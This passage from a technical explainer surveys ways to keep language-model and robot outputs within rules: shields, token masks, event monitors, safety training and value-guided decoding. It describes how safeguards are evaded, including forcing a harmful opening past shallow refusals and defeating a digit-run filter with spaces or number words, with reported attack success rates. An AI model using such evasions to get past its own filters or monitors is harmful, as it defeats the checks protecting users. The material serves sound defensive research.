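A fixed threshold can also leave the agent in a state where every action is too risky. The shield then needs a fallback, such as landing the drone or taking the least risky action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) avoids this problem by comparing each action with the safest one available. Its shield allows an action if δ times its risk is no greater than the lowest risk, where δ is a setting between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, it allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest. The safest action always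 passes, but in a bad enough state it may still be very dangerous.

Könighofer and colleagues tested both types of shield on simulated drones. In the first experiment, a drone had to deliver packages without hitting buildings or a second drone, which the shield's model treated as actively trying to collide. The shielded drone never hit either, even during training. The unshielded drone eventually earned a similar reward, but it took several times as long and collided many times before then.

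In the second experiment, wind had a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course at each step. The shields had a horizon of 20 steps and thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes. With a threshold of 0, the drone flew around the buildings and ended with a lower reward. With a threshold of 0.03 or 0.05, it flew between the buildings but stayed slightly farther from them than the unshielded drone did. It also learned faster and got a higher reward than it did with no shield or with a threshold of 0. The experiments used small grids whose rules the researchers knew exactly, so the results show what a shield does when its model is right.

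### Applying the method to text

In text, the state is the prefix and the action is the next token. Appending a token to a prefix has only one possible result, so the shield does not have to allow for outside disturbances. A prefix is dangerous only if every possible next token leads to an unsafe or dangerous prefix. In a conversation, the user's messages are moves by an opponent, but they come between replies.

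There are far too many prefixes to mark one by one, so the shield tracks the rule with an automaton, a finite-state monitor like Schneider's. Software can use the automaton to compute in advance which tokens are safe in each state. At each step the decoder looks up the current state and sets the score of every forbidden token to minus infinity, which gives that token a probability of exactly zero. This method, called a token mask, is a pre-shield. Developers already use masks to make models produce valid JSON or program code.

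The model of the world is exact here if the shield and the decoder map each token to the same characters. The guarantee covers the characters in the reply, but not what they mean to a reader.

### Example: no run of sixteen digits

Suppose a deployer wants to keep card numbers out of replies by forbidding 16 digits in a row. The automaton needs 16 states, numbered 0 to 15 by how many digits in a row the prefix ends with. Each new digit raises the count by one, and any other character resets it to 0.

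One token may hold several digits. A shield that started blocking digits only when the count reached 15 would fail, because a two-digit token takes the count from 14 straight to 16. The shield therefore has to process each token character by character. If the prefix ends in 14 digits, the result is as follows.

| Next token | Longest run it creates | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| "7" | 15 | Yes |
| "73" | 16 | No |
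| "733" | 17 | No |
| " and" | 14 | Yes, and the count returns to 0 |

For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the full table has 16 × 50,000 = 800,000 yes-or-no entries, which fit in 100 kilobytes. Working backwards adds no dangerous states, because the model can always write a space or end the reply.

Where the shield is placed changes what users see. Suppose that after 14 digits the model gives "73" a probability of 0.6, a space 0.3 and "7" 0.1. A mask removes "73" and rescales the others, so the space gets 0.75 and "7" gets 0.25. A post-shield that replaces forbidden tokens with a space also obeys the rule, but it gives the space 0.9 and "7" 0.1.

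Neither keeps the card number secret. Printed cards usually show the number in four groups of four, and the spaces reset the count. The deployer can fix this by having the automaton ignore spaces and hyphens between digits. Even then, the shield lets 15 digits through, and anyone can calculate the last digit of most card numbers from the other 15, because it is a checksum. The deployer therefore has to set a lower limit, which blocks more harmless numbers.

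The model can also write the number in words. For the test card number 4111 1111 1111 1111, it could write "four one one one" and so on, or "a four followed by fifteen ones". The count stays at 0, so the shield allows every token and the proof remains correct, but the reader still gets the whole card number. Adding English number words to the automaton would catch the first version but not the second, and it would catch neither in French. A proof about digits cannot guarantee that a reader won't learn the card number, which is the deployer's concern.

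### Example: closing every bracket in time

Unlike the digit rule, a rule with a deadline requires planning. Suppose a reply must close every bracket it opens by its 500th token. To keep the example simple, assume each bracket is a separate token and the end-of-text token doesn't count toward the limit. The state is the number of open brackets, d, and the number of tokens left, r.

A state with r = 0 and at least one open bracket is unsafe. Working backwards, a state with one token left is dangerous if two or more brackets are open, since one token can close only one of them. With two tokens left, three open brackets are too many. In general a state is dangerous when d > r, so the winning region is d ≤ r. With 20 tokens left, the shield allows these moves:

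| Open brackets | Close one | Write a word | Open another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 19 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 20 | Yes | No | No |
| 21 | Too late | Too late | Too late |

The shield prevents the reply from ever reaching the last row.

Real formats such as JSON require the shield to track more than the number of open brackets. JSON has two kinds of bracket, which must close in the right order, so the shield has to store the sequence of open brackets. It must also ignore brackets inside quoted text and ensure that a half-written field gets a value before its bracket closes. The general solution is to compute m(s), the smallest number of tokens that can complete a valid text from state s. The shield allows a token if m of the new state is no more than the number of tokens left after that token.

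Many vocabularies also contain tokens that close several brackets at once. A shield that ignores these tokens overestimates m, so it remains correct but starts closing brackets earlier than necessary. Underestimating m breaks the guarantee, so a deployer who cannot compute it exactly should choose a figure that is certainly high enough. Even with an exact m, the shield guarantees only valid JSON, and the answer inside may be cut short.

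### Masks and shields for robots

Robots are some of the clearest tests of exact rules with large neural networks, because a simulator can check every movement. *Constrained Decoding for Robotics Foundation Models* (2025) presents SafeDec, a mask for models that take camera images and an instruction such as "find an alarm clock" and produce actions as tokens. An action's safety depends on where the robot will be afterwards, so SafeDec predicts the robot's next position with a simple motion model and sets the action's score to minus infinity if that position would break the rule.

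The tests used three navigation models in simulated homes, with 200 runs for each result. Under one rule, the robot had to stay out of certain zones of one square metre. Each cell in the table shows the percentage of runs in which the robot obeyed this rule, followed by the percentage in which it completed the task.

| Decoding | SPOC | Flare | PoliFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 72 / 82.5 | 75.5 / 82 | 77 / 82.5 |
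| Turn in place when the action is unsafe | 100 / 72 | 100 / 78.5 | 100 / 75.5 |
| Mask | 100 / 72.5 | 100 / 81 | 100 / 78.5 |
| Favour safer actions without blocking any | 93 / 76 | 83 / 82.5 | 87.5 / 83.5 |

The mask achieved full compliance but lowered task success by 1 to 10 percentage points. A second rule, which kept the robot within certain rooms, lowered it by 5 to 13.5 points. The mask did slightly better than the fixed fallback in every case, probably because the model could still choose among the safe actions. The last method adds to each action's score a bonus that grows with the action's predicted safety margin. It completed more tasks than the mask, but it gives no guarantee because every action remains possible.

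Checking the rule took about a hundred-thousandth of a second per step. The guarantee holds only if the robot moves as the motion model predicts. Compliance fell slightly when the researchers added random errors of about 5% to each forward step and 3% to each turn. SafeDec's mask also checks predicted positions without computing a winning region. This works for a robot that can always turn on the spot, but a fast vehicle might have no safe action left by the time the mask first blocks one.

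Rodríguez and Sánchez (2026), in *SafeTap*, compute the winning strategy in advance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translates commands such as "trot slowly and turn left" into 17 bits that set a four-legged robot's gait, speed and posture. A shield then corrects the bits if they break a rule. The rules forbid, for example, galloping on a steep slope or exceeding speed level 3 on slippery ground. The language model is not given the formal rules. The proof covers every sequence of commands and every change in terrain, slope or battery level that the model of the environment allows.

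Rodríguez and Sánchez ran 480 simulated scenarios of 1,000 steps each. The unshielded robot broke the rules 495 times when a person gave the commands. When another language model gave them, it broke the rules 560 times, or 356 times if that model also received explanations of the shield's corrections. The shielded robot never broke the rules in any of these settings. The simulation used the same kinds of terrain and sensor readings as the shield's model, so the result confirms that the software works as proved, but it does not show whether a real robot would stay upright. They have not yet tested one.

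The shield took about 0.095 milliseconds per step, out of the 20 milliseconds available. Its larger drawback was that it slowed the robot's movement. In a separate test with vague or playful commands, such as "Show us how nervous you are", the shield intervened about 7% of the time, and the robot's average speed level fell from 10.95 to 7.08. The rules require some of that reduction, but it is unclear from the figures how much.

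### Rules about events in a conversation

Many business rules concern the order of events, such as "Do not ship the product until payment is confirmed." An automaton can easily track the order, but something must first recognise that a payment or shipment has taken place. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) uses a labeller, which can be a language model, to identify which events occurred at each step. A monitor then updates the rule to what remains to be satisfied. Once payment is confirmed, the shipping rule requires nothing more. If shipment comes first, the monitor reports a violation.

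They prove that if the labeller never makes a mistake, the monitor's verdicts are correct. When it reports a violation, no continuation can satisfy the rule, and when it reports that the rule is satisfied, no continuation can break it. The guarantee covers only detection, so the monitor may report a shipment that has already left. It also depends entirely on the labels, so the monitor will miss any shipment the labeller misses.

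Dividing the work in this way still improves accuracy. Alamdari and colleagues compared their monitor with language models that judged whole logs of an agent's actions, in tasks such as delivering packages and following a recipe. The monitor was more accurate with small models labelling events for it than the largest models were when judging alone. Giving the judging models a correct list of events did not reliably help, which suggests they did not track the order of events well.

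In another test, models had to determine whether one event eventually followed another. Smaller models began to make mistakes when the events were about 10 steps apart, and did little better than guessing as the gap approached 1,000 steps. The strongest models tested handled this rule well but were less accurate on a more complicated one. Newer models may do better, but a monitor with correct labels doesn't make these mistakes, however far apart the events are.

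Alamdari and colleagues also built a version that tries to prevent violations. It samples what the agent might do over the next three steps and intervenes if a violation looks likely. It can choose the best of five alternative actions, add a reminder of the rule to the prompt, or pass the step to a copy of the model instructed only to obey the rules. For every model and task, at least one of these methods reduced violations without a significant loss in task performance. None of them has a proven guarantee, because the samples may miss a violation and the replacement action may also break the rule. Each prediction also requires extra calls to the model, whereas the robot shield only looks up an entry in a table.

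A deployer can sometimes build a shield without a labeller. If the agent ships goods by calling the company's own software, the shield can block that call until the payment system records that the customer has paid. The guarantee then depends only on ordinary software and accurate records. A rule such as "Greet the customer warmly" still needs a labeller, because a person or a model has to judge whether a greeting is warm.

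## Training safety into the weights

Unlike a token mask, training can cover rules that have no exact definition and rules that require the model to do something. Developers need only examples of good replies or a way to score replies. But they lose the proof that the model's output will follow the rules, because training only changes how likely each reply is.

Developers add safety after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Pretraining alone gives little protection. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to two small open-weight models. The pretrained version of Llama-2-7B wrote harmful replies to 68.6% of them, and that of Gemma-7B to 85.4%. With safety training, the rates were 0% and 2.1%.

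### From examples to written policies

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. Each example pairs a prompt with a good reply, and training adjusts the weights to make each token of that reply more likely. After training on enough refusals of dangerous questions, the model refuses similar questions. But the examples contain only good replies, so the model gets no information about how bad the alternatives are.

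Reinforcement learning from human feedback adds that information. People compare pairs of replies, and a separate reward model learns to predict which reply they prefer. The language model then writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, warn that the reward model is only a proxy for what people want. People also disagree about what they want. In two early projects they cite, annotators agreed with each other 68% and 72% of the time.

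Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model, so mistakes in the labels directly affect the weights. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check two popular public datasets. In one, 82.2% of the preferred replies were unsafe, because the label only marked the safer of two replies. In the other, 87.2% of the rejected replies were safe, because the label reflected helpfulness. A deployer who trains on public data therefore has to check what each label measures.

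Later methods rely less on human labels. The OpenAI paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) traces this history. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, uses a model's critiques to score replies. OpenAI's rule-based rewards divide a policy into clauses and score replies against each one.

For its o1 and o3 models, OpenAI used deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about a written policy before it answers. The supervised stage has four steps:

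1. Developers attach the relevant policy, for example on privacy, to a prompt and instruct a reasoning model to consult it.
2. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer.
3. A judge model that also has the policy discards examples with unsafe answers.
4. Training pairs the recorded reasoning and answer with the original prompt, leaving the policy out.

The training prompt does not include the policy, so the model has to learn its content and apply it unaided. Reinforcement learning then refines the behaviour.

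### Safe partial answers

Models that learn only when to refuse can depend too much on how a request sounds. Yuan and colleagues gave o3 two prompts that asked for the same specifications for igniting a fireworks compound from a distance. o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise but refused the one that began "Tell me how to light".

For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the training to judge the reply instead of the request. Each supervised example shows a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, or a refusal that offers alternatives. OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing so that the main test is whether a reply would materially lower the barrier to harm. For instance, the model can now answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods. It should still refuse if the user states an intention to cause harm.

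In the reinforcement stage, one score rates safety (s) and another helpfulness (h), both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

r = h × s

Suppose the reward is the product of a helpfulness score h and a safety score s. A detailed dangerous answer scores h = 0.9 and s = 0, a bare refusal h = 0.1 and s = 1, and a careful general answer h = 0.6 and s = 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favours the careful answer over the refusal, which a shield cannot do by blocking. But the product also lets helpfulness make up for a mild violation. A reply with h = 0.9 and s = 0.7 would receive a reward of 0.63, more than the careful answer.

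Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic. GPT-5's reasoning version gave safe replies more often than o3, by 9 percentage points when the user's purpose was unclear and by 10 when it was malicious. Those two models differ in many other ways, so a second comparison, between two models that differed only in safety training, is more informative about the method. In that comparison, the method improved safety on the unclear prompts and left it about the same on the others, apart from a small decline on malicious requests about illicit acts. Helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than a point on a four-point scale.

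The remaining failures were also less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. On a sample of prompts about illicit behaviour, human reviewers who did not see OpenAI's policy rated 90% of GPT-5's replies and 85% of o3's as safe. Because of the choice of prompts, these rates are a poor guide to safety in ordinary traffic.

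### The shared objective

If reinforcement learning only maximised reward, the ideal model would produce nothing but its highest-scoring replies. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and it makes text repetitive and less fluent. To prevent it, training usually includes a penalty that limits how far the model departs from the starting model.

Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives to a complete reply y, π(y) the probability under the new model, and r(y) the reward. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π is from π₀:

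KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

It is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise. Training then maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where β sets the price of moving away from the start. Combining the two sums gives

J(π) = β Σ π(y) log [π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / π(y)].

Now define a target model

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the previous line gives

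J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero, so the best possible model is π\*. To get π\*, each reply's starting probability is multiplied by exp(r/β), and the results are rescaled to sum to 1.

In the earlier example with three opening words, the unguarded model was safe 67% of the time. Let the reward be 1 for a safe reply and 0 for an unsafe one, with β = 0.5. The factor is e² ≈ 7.389 for safe replies and 1 for unsafe ones, so

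Z = 0.67 × 7.389 + 0.33 × 1 ≈ 5.281

and the probability of a safe reply becomes 4.951 / 5.281 ≈ 0.938. For the first token, the same calculation for "Sure" gives 0.5 × (0.4 × 7.389 + 0.6) / 5.281 ≈ 0.34.

| First token | Probability before | Probability after | Safe replies before | Safe replies after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 0.20 | 0.28 | 100% | 100% |
| "Well" | 0.30 | 0.38 | 90% | 98.5% |
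| "Sure" | 0.50 | 0.34 | 40% | 83.1% |

The target distribution still gives unsafe replies 6.2% of the time, because removing them would increase the divergence penalty more than the reward. A model that was always safe would have a reward of 1 and a penalty of about 0.20, for a total of 0.80, compared with 0.83 for the target. Lowering β weakens the penalty and raises the share of safe replies to 99.1% at β = 0.25 and about 99.998% at β = 0.1.

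The effect also depends on the starting model. With β = 0.5, the target multiplies the odds of a safe reply by 7.389 for every prompt. If the odds start at 2 to 1, about 94% of the target's replies are safe. But if an attacker finds a prompt for which only one in 1,000 of the starting model's replies is safe, only 0.7% of the target's replies are safe.

DPO starts by rearranging the same formula to give r(y) = β log [π\*(y) / π₀(y)] + β log Z, where Z is the same for any two replies to one prompt. The difference in their rewards therefore depends only on how much each reply's probability changes from the original model to the new one. DPO adjusts the weights until that difference favours the preferred reply.

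Current practice does not always match the formula. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several projects that got better results with β = 0, which removes the penalty. Other developers train in stages and measure divergence from the latest version of the model. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), k such stages have the same target as one stage with β divided by k, so two stages at β = 0.5 would bring the example to 99.1%. In the paper's experiments, staged training earned more of the true reward than a lower β did, which the formula cannot explain.

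### Training towards the target or sampling from it

Weights do not appear in the derivation, so Korbak and colleagues separate the choice of target from the choice of how to approximate it. Training adjusts the weights so that the model comes close to π\*. A decoding method leaves the weights unchanged and samples replies from π\* or an approximation of it.

The simplest such method is rejection sampling. The system drafts a complete reply, then accepts it with probability proportional to exp(r/β). In the example, it would accept every safe draft and 13.5% of the unsafe ones, which produces exactly the 93.8% target and takes 1.4 drafts per reply on average. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that a shield can also sample the target one token at a time if it has an exact value function.

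Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, present a third option, QAlign. It starts from one complete reply, picks a random position and has the model rewrite everything after that point. It accepts or rejects the new version based on the difference in reward, then repeats the process. With enough repetitions, the replies follow π\*. QAlign needs neither the weights nor the token scores, but it needs a model that will continue a partial reply. Anthropic's newest models reject prefill, so a customer could not run QAlign on them.

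An error in the reward harms training and sampling equally. If the reward model scores a dangerous reply as safe, even a perfect approximation of π\* will favour that reply. Training also fits one set of weights to all prompts, and Faria and Smith point out that a good average can come at the expense of individual prompts. Sampling works on each prompt separately, but its accuracy is limited by the number of drafts or the quality of the value function.

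Training and sampling also differ in when they use compute. Faria and Smith estimate that one DPO run on an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 1.75 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, after which each reply takes the same compute as before. Sampling needs no such run, but it multiplies the compute used for every reply. Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026) note in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* that developers usually have to repeat safety training for every model or version.

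Deployers can act faster at the sampling stage, because a new rule can apply from the next request, whereas a fix in the weights requires more training. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic found in testing that they handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models had. It largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt, the written instructions that precede every conversation, in its claude.ai product. Developers who use the same models through the programming interface have to supply similar instructions themselves.

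The target can rule out some replies entirely. Korbak and colleagues describe a system that must never produce a curse word. Its target gives every reply with a curse word a probability of zero and rescales the probabilities of the others. In the three-word example, this would make every reply safe, with first-token probabilities of about 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30. Rejection sampling can match such a target exactly if the checker makes no mistakes, while training can only approach it.

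### Why some probability always remains

Training can't reduce the probability of a harmful reply to zero, because the softmax function gives every token with a finite score a positive probability, whatever the weights are. The probability of a complete reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is positive too. In exact arithmetic, a model that samples from its full distribution can therefore produce any text that fits within the maximum length, including any harmful text.

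Most of these probabilities are too small to matter. The total matters, however, because a deployer serves many replies. If each reply has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, and the replies are independent, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 10,000 is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

To bring this below 1%, the deployer would need a failure rate of about 1 in a million replies. Ordinary tests can easily miss failures this rare. A model that fails once in 10,000 replies has a 90% chance of passing all 1,000 prompts in a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

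Truncated sampling weakens the argument, because removing unlikely tokens makes some replies impossible. But it can still allow an unlikely harmful reply if each token in the reply is likely enough to be kept. For example, a harmful reply of ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.4, has a total probability of 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000. Top-p sampling at 0.9 would keep all ten tokens, because at most one other token can be more likely at each step, with a probability of at most 0.6.

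Failure rates are much higher under attack. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement came from training alone, but the model still failed to refuse about one request in twelve. OpenAI also uses classifiers and reviews conversations afterward to catch the requests it misses.

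### Safety in the first few tokens

A trained model can be close to the target at the start of a reply and far from it later. Suppose training moved the first-token probabilities in the example to 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34 but changed nothing after that. The model would then be safe

0.28 × 1.0 + 0.38 × 0.9 + 0.34 × 0.4 ≈ 76%

of the time, well short of 93.8%. Whenever a reply opened with "Sure", it would be as dangerous as it was before training.

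Qi and colleagues found this pattern in Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. They measured the KL divergence between each trained model and its pretrained version at every token of harmful replies. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. The trained models also began their refusals almost identically. Llama opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases.

Much of the trained models' safety came from the opening words of their refusals. When Qi and colleagues made the pretrained Llama model, which had no safety training, start its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. When the safety-trained Llama model had to continue from the first five tokens of a harmful answer, 42.1% of its replies were harmful, rising to 57% with 40 tokens.

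The training data partly explain this. People rarely write examples in which a reply starts to help with a crime and then stops. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so it receives almost no penalty for the text that would follow one.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives a further explanation. After "I'm sorry, but I can't", even a pretrained model assigns a high probability to the rest of a refusal, so training has little left to correct. In supervised fine-tuning, the push on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. The push is therefore 50 times smaller for a token at 99% than for one at 50%. Lyu and colleagues prove that updates at later positions shrink towards zero if the starting model gives each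 next token a probability close to 1.

Real models assign the next token a lower probability than the proof assumes. In measurements on two Llama models, this probability rose sharply after the opening and then levelled off at around 0.5. Lyu and colleagues therefore present the data as support for a weaker version of the assumption. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) similarly concludes that the training signal is concentrated at the start of the reply and fades as the reply continues.

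### Training that reaches further into the reply

Qi and colleagues tried to deepen the safety of Llama-2-7B by training it on "recovery" examples, each containing a harmful request, the start of a harmful answer and an abrupt refusal. They used 256 sets of request, harmful answer and refusal. In half of the training samples, the refusal came after 1 to 100 harmful tokens. To preserve the model's usefulness, they also included ordinary prompts paired with its own earlier answers.

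After this training, a forced opening of 40 harmful tokens led to a harmful reply in 4.5% of cases, down from 57%. The model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. A different attack, which adds a computer-generated string to the prompt, still succeeded 18.4% of the time, down from 36.5%. Prateek Mittal, one of the researchers, said in Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deep safety training is necessary for stronger defences but not sufficient.

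Kumar and colleagues kept the training examples the same but changed their order. They sorted preference pairs from easy to hard, according to how close the model's own reply was to the safe one. They then ran DPO in three stages, each starting from the model the previous stage produced. They tested this on three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters whose original safeguards had been removed.

| Average over the three models | Standard DPO | Staged training |
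|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies on unfamiliar test sets | 23.5% | 9.9% |
| Success rate of five jailbreak methods | 37.4% | 20.9% |
| Suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 | 3.3 | 9.0 |

The last row shows how far training lowered the logarithm of each unsafe token's probability. A value of 3.3 means a typical token became about 27 times less likely, and 9.0 means about 8,100 times less likely. Refusals of harmless prompts stayed near zero. Attacks that forced a harmful opening still succeeded against the staged models 15% to 29% of the time. One likely reason is that suppression was measured only on the wording of recorded replies, and a model can express the same harmful content in other words.

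Lyu and colleagues doubt that depth is the right goal. A model tends to continue whatever it has just written, and they show that a reply can turn harmful even after a long refusal. They therefore train on the points, anywhere in a reply, where the current model is most likely to turn harmful. *ShallowDefend* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view and concentrates protection early in the reply. Its model first writes an assessment of the request and a decision, which governs the rest of the reply. The effect of training peaks around the decision and then fades, so a wrong decision probably leaves the later text with little protection.

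Some methods train on a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes between reading a prefix and scoring the next token. Lyu and colleagues mention training that disturbs these numbers in the most damaging way the software can find, then teaches the model to behave safely anyway. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of a model's turn into the middle of harmful replies. At those tokens, a simple linear test could separate harmful from harmless replies, and the signal grew stronger as the reply went on. The internal activity evidently still contained a usable sign of harm long after the models had stopped acting on it.

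Similarly, Jianwei Li, who wrote *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) with Jung-Eun Kim, told NC State that models need ways to reassess throughout a response whether they are heading in a safe direction.

Most of this evidence comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, some of them old. Newer models start out safer. Shen and colleagues found that Qwen3 was already so safe under several kinds of attack that extra protection added little. Kumar and colleagues' method likewise removed only a few remaining violations from models that still had their original safety training. None of these studies measured depth in the largest hosted models, whose weights and token scores outsiders cannot inspect.

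### What a deployer gains from trained safety

Training safety into the weights does not change the computation per token, and the output does not have to wait for a second system. Training a model to reason about a policy is a partial exception because the reasoning adds tokens.

A trained model can also judge a request in context. The whole conversation is part of the prefix, so the model can answer the same question fully in one setting and cautiously in another. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including serious cases in which only the wider context revealed the danger, and refused fewer harmless requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 responded harmlessly to a high proportion of harmful requests and had one of the lowest rates of needless refusal among recent models.

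Newer models are not always safer. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt again improved the results. Deployers therefore need to repeat their safety tests when they change versions, using the system prompt their product will run with.

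Every unmodified copy of a model keeps its safety training. Until someone retrains it, a copy running offline on a laptop has the same trained refusals as one in the publisher's data centre.

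## Building a shield from a learned safety judge

A deployer cannot turn a rule such as "give no help with a crime" into a table of permitted tokens, so the shield needs a trained judge. Developers usually train judges on complete replies, but a shield has to choose each token before the reply is complete. It therefore needs an estimate of how a reply that starts with "Sure" is likely to end.

### The value function

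The value function gives the probability that the finished reply will be safe, given the prefix. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, define it as follows. Let r = 1 if the complete reply to prompt x is safe and r = 0 if it is not. After t tokens, the value is

V(x, y₁…yₜ) = P(r = 1 | x, y₁…yₜ),

assuming that the base model writes the rest. In the three-word example, "Sorry" has a value of 1.0, "Well" 0.9 and "Sure" 0.4. Before the first word the value is 0.67, the average of these three weighted by their probabilities. Because the base model writes the rest, the values depend on that model, its system prompt and its decoding settings. A deployer who changes any of these has to estimate the values again.

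Estimating a value by sampling continuations is slow. Even 100 continuations of "Sure" would leave a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and the shield would need a new set for every candidate token at every step. Shields therefore use a trained predictor instead. Einbinder and colleagues had a base model answer 5,000 prompts, 16 or 24 times each. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, labelled each complete reply as safe or unsafe. A small network then learned to predict that label from the base model's internal activity after each token. Similar openings led to both safe and unsafe replies, so the network had to learn how often each outcome follows.

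### Reweighting, adding and resampling

Controlled decoding, which Mudgal and colleagues introduced in 2023, multiplies each token's probability p by a factor that grows with its value:

q(token) = p(token) · exp(λV) / Z,

where λ sets the strength and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With λ = 2, the probability of "Sure" falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the chance of a safe reply rises from 67% to 81% if the base model writes the rest unaided. With λ = 10 it reaches 96%, but the probability of "Sorry" more than triples, from 0.20 to 0.64. Strong reweighting therefore favours refusals even over answers that would have been safe nine times in ten.

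The formula gives a different result from the target of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, although the two look alike with λ in place of 1/β. The target multiplies the probability of each complete reply by exp(r/β), so its factor for a token is the average of exp(r/β) over the replies that follow that token. For "Sure" with β = 0.5, that average is 0.4 × 7.389 + 0.6 ≈ 3.56. Controlled decoding uses exp(2 × 0.4) ≈ 2.23, which penalises "Sure" more heavily than the target does.

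ARGS, a method from 2024, adds the value V instead of multiplying by it. It takes the most likely tokens, computes p + wV for each and picks the token with the highest score. In the example, it opens every reply with "Sure" when the weight w is below 0.4, "Well" when w is between 0.4 and 1, and "Sorry" when w is above 1. A small change in w can change the opening of every reply.

CARDS (2025) uses rejection sampling, one of the methods that the previous section applied to complete replies. As Einbinder and colleagues implement it for single tokens, the shield draws a token from the base model and accepts it with probability

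min{1, exp((V − τ)/b)},

where τ is a target that rises as the reply gets longer and b sets how sharply acceptance falls below the target. With τ = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the shield always accepts "Sorry" and "Well" but accepts "Sure" only about once in 150 draws.

Einbinder and colleagues criticise all three methods for setting no limit on unnecessary interventions, which are changes to replies that would have been safe anyway. In their tests, these methods changed every reply.

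### Mixing in a safer model

SafeDecoding (2024) does without a separate judge. Its developers fine-tune a copy of the base model to be more cautious, then combine the two models' probabilities. Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, give the formula as

F(token) = P(token) + α · (P′(token) − P(token)),

where P comes from the base model and P′ from the cautious one. SafeDecoding considers only tokens that rank high in both models, and it applies the formula only to the first few tokens of the reply.

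Suppose the cautious model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.7, "Well" 0.2 and "Sure" 0.1. With α = 0.3, the mixture gives them probabilities of 0.35, 0.27 and 0.38, and 74.5% of replies are safe. With α = 0.8, the probabilities are 0.60, 0.22 and 0.18, and 87% of replies are safe. The cautious model replaces the judge here, because the mixture lowers the probability of any token to which the cautious model assigns a lower probability than the base model does.

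Wang and colleagues replace the cautious copy with a much smaller model, which avoids fine-tuning the large one. They trained TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, to recover from harmful openings, and used it to guard models with 7 and 13 billion. A small model is worse at most tasks, so mixing in its predictions constantly would make the answers worse. Their shield therefore measures how often the two models agree over each run of seven tokens. Agreement is usually high on ordinary requests, and the shield then keeps mostly to tokens that both models rank highly. If none of the large model's top tokens are among the small model's, the shield uses the large model's list. When agreement drops, the shield pools both models' top tokens and gives the small model more weight, so it can choose a refusal even if the large model gives it a low probability.

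The method was effective against attacks that force the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer. On Llama2-13b, the share of successful attacks fell from 32.4% to 5.5%, while SafeDecoding only lowered it to 30.6%. On Vicuna, a less secure model, it fell from 68.8% to 10.3%. The method also lowered Llama2-13b's score on school mathematics problems from 32.3% to 26.5%. It doesn't guarantee safety, because the shield relies only on the small model's disagreement and will let through a harmful request that the small model also classifies as harmless.

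### Filtering tokens by value

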